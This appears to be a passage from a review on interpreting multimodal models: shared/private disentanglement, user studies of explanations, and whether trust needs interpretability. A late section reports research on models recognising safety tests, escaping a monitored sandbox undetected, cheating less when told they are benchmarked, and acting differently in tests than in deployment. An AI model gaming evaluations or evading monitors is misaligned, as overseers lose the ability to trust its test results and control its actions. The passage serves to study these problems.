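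Even a careful edit doesn't show whether an explanation holds for inputs unlike those tested. Nikankin and colleagues used prompts that fit a fixed template and have one-word answers, and Pach and colleagues measured steering only on a white image and ImageNet photos. If deleting an "effusion" atom reliably changes the diagnosis for adults' X-rays, the model may still depend on something else for children's X-rays or those from a different machine. A hospital would have to repeat the edit on those X-rays to find out.

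## Models built to keep shared and private information apart

The methods described so far are all used to interpret a network that has already been trained. Researchers can instead train or adapt a network so that its representation is divided into labelled parts, such as one for information the modalities share and one for information specific to each. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models with this kind of built-in explanation. Researchers still need to check the labels, because a part labelled "shared" may also contain other information.

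### Splitting an autoencoder's code

*Learning Factorized Multimodal Representations* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early neural model of this kind. The model has one set of factors shared by all modalities, which it uses to predict labels such as sentiment, and another set for each modality, which it needs to generate that modality's data.

Drexler, Risk and colleagues (2025), in *DeepJIVE*, extend an older statistical method that writes each modality's data as a joint component plus an individual component plus noise. The older method is linear, and DeepJIVE replaces its matrices with neural networks. For each modality k, one encoder computes a joint code j and another a private code s. Two decoders turn the codes back into data, and their outputs are added together. One version minimizes

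$$L=\sum_k\lVert X_k-D^J_k(j_k)-D^S_k(s_k)\rVert+\sum_{k<l}\lVert j_k-j_l\rVert+\gamma\sum_k\lVert r_k(j_k)\rVert$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second makes two scans of the same patient produce the same joint code. In the third, r is a small side network that predicts the private code from the joint code, and the loss penalizes accurate predictions.

If the side network is a single linear layer, the penalty misses nonlinear relations between the joint and private codes. For example, if the joint code is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the private code is its square, the best linear prediction of the private code is just its average, even though the joint code determines it completely. Shared information also spills into the private codes when the joint code has too few dimensions, and private details enter the joint code when it has too many.

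To check what each code captured, Drexler and colleagues made pairs of images that showed the same handwritten digit under different patterns. The joint code reproduced mostly the digit and the private codes mostly the patterns, with some mixing between them. Adding layers generally reduced the mixing but also worsened the picture reproduced from the joint code.

An image decoded from the joint code or the private code alone can look like nonsense even when that code is useful. Suppose the decoder's last layer sets a pixel's brightness to max(0, a + b − 1), where a comes from the joint code and b from the private one. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the brightness is 0.5. Setting either term to zero turns the pixel black, so both codes seem to carry no information although the pixel needs both.

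Drexler and colleagues recommend changing one joint variable slightly in both directions and looking at the difference between the resulting images. They did this with a network trained on 821 pairs of brain scans. Each pair had an MRI and a PET scan showing amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The joint variable that mattered most for recognizing the disease linked thinner outer brain tissue to more amyloid, as expected. It also linked denser tissue near the corpus callosum to more amyloid, so even this variable is hard to describe with a single label.

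### Adding labelled parts to finished encoders

Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler (2026), in *MultiLoReFT*, leave two pretrained encoders unchanged and learn three sets of directions, R_s for shared information and R₁ and R₂ for private information:

1. The encoders produce the embeddings h₁ and h₂.
2. Small networks replace the values of h₁ along R_s and R₁ with new ones and leave the rest of it almost unchanged. They do the same for h₂ along R_s and R₂.
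3. Projecting the edited embeddings onto R₁ and R₂ gives the private parts. Projecting both onto R_s and averaging gives the shared part.

Training uses no task labels. One term of the loss penalizes statistical dependence between the parts, including nonlinear dependence that a linear side network misses. Another penalizes overlap between the shared and private directions. The third is a contrastive term. Given an X-ray and a report, the model would have to identify the right X-ray embedding using the X-ray's private part and the report's shared part. The report's shared part helps only if it describes something the X-ray also shows.

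Tonekaboni and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each part. In their first simulation, where guessing gives about 25%, the accuracies were:

| Part given to the classifier | Shared label | Label private to modality 1 | Label private to modality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 100% | 37.8% | 44.9% |
| Private to modality 1 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 25.5% |
| Private to modality 2 | 61.5% | 26.0% | 89.8% |

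Each label is easiest to read from the part meant to hold it, but the shared label can still be read from the first private part 82% of the time. Two competing methods separated the information less well, with the shared label readable from every part at least 99% of the time.

Private information also leaked into the shared part in real data. For photographs with English or French captions, the caption's language could be predicted from the shared part 77.2% of the time, although nothing in a photograph determines that language. Predictions from the private image part were no better than chance. The shared part averages projections from both modalities, so the language information presumably came from the text.

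In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) built MultiLoReFT into a tool for examining embeddings and applied it to electrocardiograms and heart MRI scans from UK Biobank. Male and female patients separated most clearly in the shared part, which is plausible because both kinds of recording reflect a patient's sex. This evidence comes from a plot, and real data have no known factors to check it against.

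### Why a clean split may not exist

Some leakage is unavoidable, however well a model is trained. Suppose an X-ray shows a small, medium or large effusion, each equally often, and the report mentions it in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases, respectively. The X-ray then gives 0.35 bits of information about whether the report mentions the effusion. To keep all of it, the shared part must distinguish the three sizes, which takes 1.58 bits, so it also contains 1.23 bits of private detail. Merging medium with large reduces the shared part to 0.92 bits but keeps only 0.26 of the 0.35 bits.

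Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, make this trade-off explicit. Their first training step chooses the shared part Z of modality X₁ to maximize

$$I(Z;X_2)-\beta\,I(Z;X_1\mid X_2)$$

Two quantities describe the shared part, Z. The first is how much information it carries about the other modality, and the second is how much private detail it carries. A second step learns a private part that covers what remains. In simulations with noisy data, private labels could still be read from the shared part when β was small, but raising β made both private and shared labels harder to read. The boundary between "shared" and "private" therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of β.

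The labels "shared" and "private" are even harder to apply with three modalities, because two may share a factor that the third lacks. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to interpret such factors.

### A score for every combination

Interpretable tensor fusion, or InTense, labels the contributions to the output instead of the information in the embedding. In Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, each modality has an encoder that produces a vector f. Each pair of modalities also gets a vector containing every product of one number from each. With two modalities, the output is

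$$\hat y=\langle w_1,f_1\rangle+\langle w_2,f_2\rangle+\langle w_{12},f_1\otimes f_2\rangle+b$$

Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the lengths of the weight vectors. In the setting Varshneya and colleagues used, the relevance score of a modality or pair is the length of its weight vector divided by the sum of all the lengths. If the three lengths are 3, 1 and 1, the scores are 60%, 20% and 20%.

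Without a correction, these scores overstate interactions. Suppose the encoders output (1, u) and (1, v), so that the products are 1, u, v and uv. The sum 3u + 4v involves no interaction. Computing it from the separate modalities takes weights of total length 3 + 4 = 7, while computing it from the products takes a single weight vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The penalty is lower for the shorter length, so training would attribute a purely additive relation entirely to the pair.

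Varshneya and colleagues fix this by subtracting each vector's average before multiplying, which turns constants into zeros. Three modalities need a further correction. If the second and third always agree and are either 1 or −1, their product is always 1, so the triple product equals the first modality.

On synthetic letter sequences where the label was the exclusive-or of two modalities and a third was irrelevant, InTense gave a high score only to the right pair, whereas an earlier method favoured the combination of all three. This is a good test of the correction, but the modalities carried independent signals. If two modalities always carry the same number u, their product is u², which can be computed from either one alone, and subtracting averages does not determine how to assign the credit.

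Results on real data show that the relevance scores are hard to read as amounts. In detecting humour in talks, models given only text, audio or video had similar accuracy (58.3%, 57.2% and 57.3%), but the relevance scores were 0.77, 0.15 and 0.07. The penalty probably favours one modality when several carry similar information.

### Separate branches for a diagnosis

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, designed a diagnostic model for patients who lack some of the tests. It works in four steps:

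1. An encoder turns each available modality into tokens, and a generator fills in the missing ones from the patient's other data.
2. The model marks every token as observed or generated, then mixes the modalities with self-attention and further layers.
3. Separate branches predict the diagnosis from one modality's tokens, from a pair's, or from all of them. Four modalities give 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 branches.
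4. The final probability is a weighted sum of the branches' probabilities. The weights are higher for observed inputs and for confident predictions.

Each branch's contribution is divided equally among the modalities it reads. Suppose a model with only MRI and blood tests has these branches (the numbers are invented):

| Branch | Weight | Probability of Alzheimer's | Contribution | MRI's portion |
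|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Blood | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Pair | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.105 |

The contributions add up to the final probability of 0.76. MRI's portion is 0.455, or 60% of it.

The arithmetic is exact, but the branch labels are doubtful because self-attention mixes information from the other modalities into the MRI tokens before they reach the "MRI" branch. When Wan and colleagues hid patients' genetic data, the generated replacement still received 16.8% of the credit, down from 27.5%, even though all its patient-specific information came from the other three modalities.

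They present the drop as evidence that the model relies less on generated data. The formula makes a drop likely anyway, because it assigns observed modalities a reliability of 1 and generated ones a reliability below 1.

They also checked the contributions against Shapley values from two separately trained classifiers. All three methods ranked MRI first for Alzheimer's disease, and behaviour and environment first for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). This suggests that these modalities are informative, but it doesn't show what information each branch uses. A direct test would be to change a patient's genetic data while keeping the MRI fixed, and see whether the MRI branch's prediction changes.

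### Synergy and the inside of a part

Splitting a representation into shared and private parts leaves no obvious place for synergy, which is information available only from the modalities together. In the exclusive-or case, each input is private, and the answer appears only when a later layer combines them.

Information that looks irrelevant to the target can still help predict it. Suppose one sensor records y + n, where y is the target and n is background noise, and another records only n. The second recording contains no information about y by itself, but subtracting it from the first gives y exactly. A model that discarded n as a shared nuisance could not do this subtraction. In *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition*, Huang, Srivastava and Wang (2026) analyse a model with shared, private and nuisance factors and show that all three kinds can give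 rise to synergy, so the factors do not correspond one to one with redundancy, unique information and synergy.

InTense and CERD do have places for combinations, although CERD's single-modality branches can contain synergy too, because of the earlier mixing.

Even when correct, the label "shared" describes where information occurs but not what it is about. Rotating the coordinates within a part leaves two of MultiLoReFT's three loss terms unchanged, and as with the identifiability theorems, recovering a block does not separate its factors. Finding out whether the shared part represents an effusion still requires probes, dictionaries or edits.

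### What the labels cost in accuracy

The clearest evidence of a cost comes from InTense, which Varshneya and colleagues compared with an unrestricted multimodal transformer:

| Task | InTense | Unrestricted transformer | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (MUStARD) | 69.6% | 71.2% | 1.6 |
| Sentiment (MOSI) | 79.7% | 82.7% | 3.0 |
| Humour (UR-FUNNY) | 65.1% | 66.2% | 1.1 |
| Sentiment (MOSEI) | 81.5% | 82.1% | 0.6 |

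They describe the drop in performance as within 2%, but for MOSI this holds only for their simpler model without interactions, which reached 80.8%. Part of the drop may come from using recurrent networks as encoders. With transformer encoders, the gap shrank to 0.4 points for humour but grew slightly for MOSI.

CERD was more accurate than a version with only the branch that reads everything, at 65.7% versus 62.5% for Alzheimer's disease and 63.2% versus 61.0% for ADHD. The separation itself may not explain the gain, because the extra branches also add training signals and let the model average several predictions.

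MultiLoReFT matched or slightly beat ordinary fusion. In recognizing emotions in video clips, for example, it scored 76.0%, against 75.8% for the best ordinary fusion method. But the classifier received the whole edited embeddings, including everything outside the labelled directions, so these figures don't measure how much performance would drop if it used only the labelled parts. Drexler and colleagues report that DeepJIVE recognized Alzheimer's disease better than two separate autoencoders did, but they did not test an unrestricted joint network.

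On small and medium-sized tasks, separating shared and private information seems to lower performance by at most about three points, and sometimes not at all. The effect on current general-purpose models is unknown because these experiments used far smaller networks. MultiLoReFT might be the easiest method to scale up because it does not change the encoders, but Tonekaboni and colleagues tested it on encoders such as BERT-base, which dates from 2018.

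Some work on multimodal language models uses a similar division for fine-tuning. *MokA* (2025) fine-tunes LLaMA2-based models with a separate compression matrix for each modality and one shared output matrix. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for MLLMs via Implicit Modality Decomposition* (2026) divides the added parameters into text-specific, non-text-specific and shared ones. Both label weights as shared or modality-specific, which is easier than labelling information that way, since text tokens can also carry information from the image.

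## Studies of people using the explanations

Researchers who test explanations on people measure several outcomes, including whether people agree on a label, trust the model, and can predict what it will do. They sometimes treat success on one as evidence for another. Suppose ten radiologists look at the X-rays and reports that most activate a feature in a diagnostic model. All ten might name the feature "effusion" and become more willing to follow the model's advice. But if the feature actually responds to the use of a portable X-ray machine, they will wrongly predict that the model will call a healthy patient's portable X-ray normal.

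### Naming features with MultiViz

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, presented a tool that explains a multimodal model in four stages:

1. Unimodal importance: the tool highlights the words and image regions that matter most to the output.
2. Cross-modal interactions: it looks for parts of one modality that change the effect of parts of another. One method computes the second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which is 0 for an additive model such as f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 1 for f = x₁x₂.
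3. Representations: for a neuron in the last hidden layer, it shows which parts of the current example activate the neuron, and which other examples activate it most.
4. Prediction: a sparse linear model approximates how these neurons combine into an answer.

To test the third stage, they asked 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning to name neurons in LXMERT, the visual question-answering model. Three groups of five each saw different views of the same 12 neurons. (The main text gives 20 items, but the appendix describes 12 after a practice one.) The researchers sorted the 180 names by hand into 29 concepts and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

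| What the group saw | Confidence (1 to 5) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One example, highlighted | 1.74 | 0.18 |
| Also the examples that activate the neuron most and least | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| The same, with highlighting on every example | 4.50 | 0.69 |

For one neuron, people who saw a single example suggested a mirror, brushing teeth, a bathroom, material and no concept. With every view available, all five said it responds to questions about what something is made of.

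Five people per group are enough to support the claim that extra examples help, because average confidence more than doubled while the spread within each group was only about 0.5. But five are too few to show that highlighting improves agreement, since one unusually careful person could account for a rise from 0.60 to 0.69. Having only 12 neurons is another limit. With every view, the five people agreed completely on 7 of them. If those 12 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of neurons with complete agreement would run from about 30% to 80%.

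The larger problem is that nobody knows the right names for the neurons. Adding participants would not solve this, because everyone in a group saw the same examples and could make the same mistake. A better test would give people new inputs and ask them to predict which ones activate the neuron.

### Sorting errors and judging interactions

In a second study, 10 people sorted a model's wrong answers into failures to perceive one modality, failures to connect the modalities, and failures to reason from correct perceptions. Five used MultiViz, and five saw only the question, the image, the right answer and the model's answer. On 23 of LXMERT's errors, agreement was 0.14 without MultiViz and 0.60 with it. For an older model on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about simple 3D shapes, agreement was 0.05 without MultiViz and 0.67 with it. In both cases, average confidence was below 3 without MultiViz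 and above 4 with it.

Again there were no correct answers to compare with, and people who follow the same misleading highlight will agree on the wrong category. Liang and colleagues checked the second-derivative highlights on 52 pairs of phrases and objects, using a model that answers CLEVR questions almost perfectly. The right object was among the top two 81% of the time but came first in only 56% of cases. On ordinary photographs with another model, the highlights found the right object 44% of the time, compared with 34% for random matching.

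A third exercise is more convincing because anyone can check what it found. Three people used MultiViz to examine five neurons that were especially active on LXMERT's errors, and found that two responded to questions about colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of the examples in which "blue" was the correct or predicted answer. The researchers then found a bug in a popular version of the software that swapped the red and blue channels of every image. A simple table of accuracy by answer might also have revealed the problem.

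*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) splits a model's score into an additive part and an interaction, using the same averages as EMAP. It then applies LIME, which hides random words or image regions and fits a linear model to the changes in the score. For the question "What is the table made of?", the image's separate contribution came from a bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which suggest "glass". The interaction came only from the table. On synthetic data with known answers, DIME's weights correlated with the true ones at 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LIME alone.

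Five people then judged whether each of 52 LXMERT answers depended mainly on the text, the image, their interaction, or both separate contributions and interactions. With LIME, their average confidence was 2.23 out of 5 and their agreement was 0.18. With DIME, these rose to 3.77 and 0.57. Everyone saw LIME first, so some of the improvement may come from looking at each case twice. LIME also doesn't separate interactions from other effects, so people had to guess what DIME shows directly. Lyu and colleagues report only confidence and agreement, though they could also have compared the judgements with the calculated sizes of the separate contributions and interactions.

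They also used DIME to judge whether LXMERT had found the part of the image needed to answer each question. They report classifying 118 cases, 69 of them as complete successes, but the counts in their three categories add up to 138. The claim that LXMERT found everything it needed about half the time is therefore uncertain.

### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can check people's predictions of a model's output by running the model. In another MultiViz study, 15 people in groups of three predicted the outputs of three models, with 20 items per model. For LXMERT, accuracy was 55% with only the first stage of MultiViz and 81.7% with all four. The last stage accounted for 10 points of the increase, or six more correct answers out of 60. In another test with 100 items, accuracy with the full tool was 80%.

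The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the first stage helped. People could also see the explanations while they predicted the model's answer, and the tool had computed those explanations for that same answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that an explanation that encoded the answer would get a perfect score in such a test without teaching anyone how the model works. Something similar may have happened in MultiViz's sentiment task, where all three people predicted every output correctly once they saw the examples that most activated the relevant neurons.

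*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of visual question answering, did include people who saw no explanations. It recruited 280 online workers. Each practised on 50 images and then predicted the model's behaviour on 50 more, always with the same question. People guessed the model's exact answer 21% of the time without feedback during practice and 51% of the time with it. Always choosing the model's most common answer to each question would have given 31%, so the people who received feedback had learned more than which answers were most common.

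Adding attention maps, heatmaps or the model's confidence levels made no significant difference, whether people saw them during practice, during the test or both. The study used only seven questions and a 2016 model, and it did not test named features. But it is direct evidence that people can learn to predict a multimodal model from examples of its behaviour, and that common explanations may add little.

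Colin and colleagues avoided leaks by hiding the explanations during the test. They recruited 1,150 people to learn how image classifiers behave. Each person went through three rounds of five training images, followed by seven new images without heatmaps. Dividing the accuracy of people trained with heatmaps by that of people trained without them gives a measure of usefulness. These are the accuracies in the last round:

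| Training | Huskies and wolves | Two kinds of leaf | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, which a heatmap makes easy to see. The fox images came from ImageNet, and the classifier had misclassified half of them. None of the six heatmap methods helped with the foxes. A heatmap can show that the ears matter but not what about them matters, so it is of little use when both animals have similar ears. Methods that scored higher on a standard test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful.

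*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) found that people did poorly with automatically discovered concepts. Its 240 participants judged whether attributes such as leg position and colour mattered to a classifier of cartoon animals, rather than predicting its outputs. The researchers had measured the true effects of these attributes. After exclusions, people who saw only a grid of images sorted by the model's score were right 80.8% of the time. People who saw edited images that changed the prediction scored 84.5%, which was not significantly better. Those who saw concepts, presented as sets of images with highlighted regions, scored 32.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

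This result is a reason for caution about discovered features, but it may not apply to all of them. The concepts correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34), and the highlighting often covered the entire animal, so people couldn't tell whether it referred to colour, shape or pose. A well-named atom with a strong effect might work better.

Results for text classifiers are also mixed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples during training and see how the prediction and its explanation changed, but explanations still didn't help them predict new outputs, even for linear models. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), concept explanations improved people's predictions, which were 98.3% and 86.7% accurate on two tasks. But people saw the explanations while predicting, so part of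 the gain may have come from explanations that revealed the model's output.

### Clinicians: preference and trust

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for these tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that a combined form of explanation got some of the best ratings but did not clearly help people predict the model's behavior. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people approved a model for use even when they knew it was biased.

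In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation or both.

Participants liked the written explanations best and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate, although all versions were equally accurate. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the written explanations did 7.3 points worse than people who saw both written explanations and heatmaps. The combination helped most when correct advice came with medically accurate explanations and wrong advice came with inaccurate ones. Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

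Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students. Participants gave the best ratings to a box around the finding combined with a written report, which scored 4.18 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 2.73 for a heatmap. Even with this combination, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, and across all explanation methods, about half of the participants trusted false ones.

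Both studies are about explanations in several formats, not the contents of a joint representation. Wagner and Schlippe assembled some of their examples themselves, for instance by adding a report to an image from a public dataset. The word "multimodal" can also be misleading. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which recruited seven radiologists, it refers to two networks that process the same scan. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a study in which clinicians use features from a true image–text representation to predict a model's diagnoses.

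### When one model names another's features

A dictionary with thousands of atoms is too large for people to label, so researchers often use a language model. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, did this for MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays:

1. For each atom, they collected 50 examples, half of which activated it strongly and half not at all.
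2. GPT-4o described what the active examples had in common.
3. A language model read only this description and up to 200 new examples, and predicted which ones would activate the atom.
4. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations.

The score, F₁, combines precision P, the share of predicted activations that are real, with recall R, the share of real activations that the description catches:

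$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 100 of the 200 examples activate the atom. If the language model picks 120 and 90 are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and the score is 0.82. If the description is so vague that the model picks all 200, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is still 0.67. A score therefore has to be well above 0.67 to be strong evidence for a description, although Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as random performance. They found that recall was consistently higher than precision because the descriptions tended to be too general.

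Of the 16,384 atoms, only 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted its ability to read X-rays. An atom named "pleural effusion" might therefore respond to fluid in the image, to words in the report or to both. Some of the low-scoring atoms may represent visual details that are missing from the text.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) avoids the text-only problem with another scoring method. It used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to name features from images, and then to rank each feature's true name against the names of four other features chosen at random. Random ranking would put the true name third on average. But a broad name like "knee scan" could easily rank above four names about chests and brains, even if the feature responds only to torn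 ligaments.

Little is known so far about how closely such scores agree with human judgement for joint representations. The LatentLens study reported agreement between human raters and GPT-5, but on a different task, judging whether words fitted an image. Bouzid and colleagues report no comparison with radiologists, and *MedSAE* (2025), which also used MedGemma to name features, says that medical experts still need to validate the results.

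Researchers also use language models in place of people in prediction tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a capable language model may solve the task itself and so match the classifier's answers without using the explanation.

Even an accurate name may not predict how an atom affects the output. One MAIRA-2 atom scored 0.86 with the name "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery". When Bouzid and colleagues steered the model with it, more than half of the reports changed in unrelated ways, and the content about notifications changed in almost none. In one report, the model added a collapsed lung and a second effusion. Across the atoms they tested, at most 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. The steering method, which pushed every token by the same amount, may be partly responsible.

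## Whether sound reasoning about a model requires interpretable representations

The claim that sound reasoning about a black-box model requires interpretable representations rests on an argument with five steps:

1. People can test a model on only finitely many inputs.
2. Different internal processes can give the same outputs on all of those inputs and different outputs on others.
3. The tests therefore do not determine what the model will do with a new input.
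4. A justified conclusion about a new input requires knowledge of the process that will handle it.
5. People can know that process only if the model's representations are interpretable.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine for every patient with an effusion and for nobody else. A model that detects effusions and a model that detects the portable machine will both get a perfect score on that hospital's X-rays, no matter how many are tested. At a second hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the model that detects the machine will report an effusion in every patient. Critics mostly dispute steps 4 and 5.

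### Who makes the argument

Reviews of the field tend to assume the conclusion. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls interpretability and explainability essential for trust in high-stakes uses. It defines interpretability as internal structures that people can understand directly, and explainability as techniques that analyse a model's behaviour from outside, after the fact. Since it counts both as routes to trust, its claim does not establish step 5.

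In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin argues for models that are interpretable from the start. Many after-the-fact explanations are simpler models that imitate the original. If the imitation matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with a diagnostic model on 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

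Even when two models' outputs agree, they may produce them for different reasons, which is step 2 of the argument. A dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, is an example. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race mattered after they accounted for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age in a way that their model could not represent, and may not depend on race once this is accounted for.

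Rudin's criticism of explanations applies to multimodal models better than her remedy does, which is to build models that people can read from the start. She thinks such models usually lose little accuracy, partly because so many different models fit the same data about equally well that a simple one is probably among them. But much of her evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so a multimodal network has to learn its readable parts, and in the attempts so far those parts have leaked information into one another.

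In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers grow general-purpose models more than they build them, and that they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour or rule it out without understanding the models' internal mechanisms. For example, developers can currently discover jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

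His most distinctive argument is that behaviour is poor evidence of honesty, because a deceptive system would also behave well when questioned. He compares questioning a system to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can tell an investigator something but is plainly unreliable.

### Models that recognize tests

Recent results from AI testing make this argument stronger than it was in 2025. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

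凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI used a version with its safeguards switched off.

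Written reasoning, a possible middle way between watching a model's behaviour and reading its hidden vectors, is becoming less informative too. 凤凰网科技 also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The evidence on this is mixed:

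- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the environment belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work.
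- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but naming the objective of the test did. The right objective and a wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

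The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because peralice's line also suggests what the benchmark measures. If knowing the objective matters more than knowing there is a test, a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize evaluations, so the problem isn't confined to American companies.

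This strengthens step 3, since ordinary sampling assumes that being in the sample does not change the result. It strengthens step 5 less. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes what Anthropic found when it examined the internals of Mythos 5.2. Investigators with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits and found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company barely estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Comparing behaviour with and without the awareness would provide both estimates.

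Some remedies don't involve hidden vectors. AISI built a more realistic test, modelled on a coding agent at work inside an AI company, that substantially reduces how often models consider that they might be in a test. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is another such remedy. Interpretability can also help directly. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to being tested, and misbehaviour rose in some of the tests. Anthropic needed only a handful of directions to do this, far short of a full account of the model.

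These results all concern agents on long tasks. A classifier that takes an X-ray and a report and outputs one probability is very unlikely to behave strategically in a test. Its test score could still overstate its performance at the hospital if the test images come from a better-curated archive than the hospital's own.

### The case for track records

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that the mechanism of lithium in mood disorders is still uncertain. Trials had shown that the drugs work, and London thinks diagnostic software should be held to the same standard. He wants regulators and hospitals to establish how accurate a system is for a specific task and restrict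 its use to that task.

He also distrusts explanations that sound right, because medicine has a poor record with them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, for example, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Researchers partly understood the mechanism and had expected the drugs to save lives, because they suppress the irregular heartbeats that predict sudden death after a heart attack.

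Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, gives this position a philosophical basis. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight in this way. *Grounds for Trust*, a 2018 paper by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applies the idea to computer simulations. It bases reliability on checks that the program does what its makers intended, comparisons with real data, tests of robustness, the history of similar systems and expert judgement. None of these requires anyone to follow the whole computation.

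Statistics supports them against step 4. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen patients, the highest error rate *p* that is compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients, its true error rate is below about 0.1%. This holds for any internal process, including the portable-machine detector, as long as future patients come from the same population.

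The bound is much less reassuring for rare disasters. A developer would need about three million trouble-free tests to show that something happens less than once in a million uses, and a model with a billion users could still have up to a thousand such events for every billion uses.

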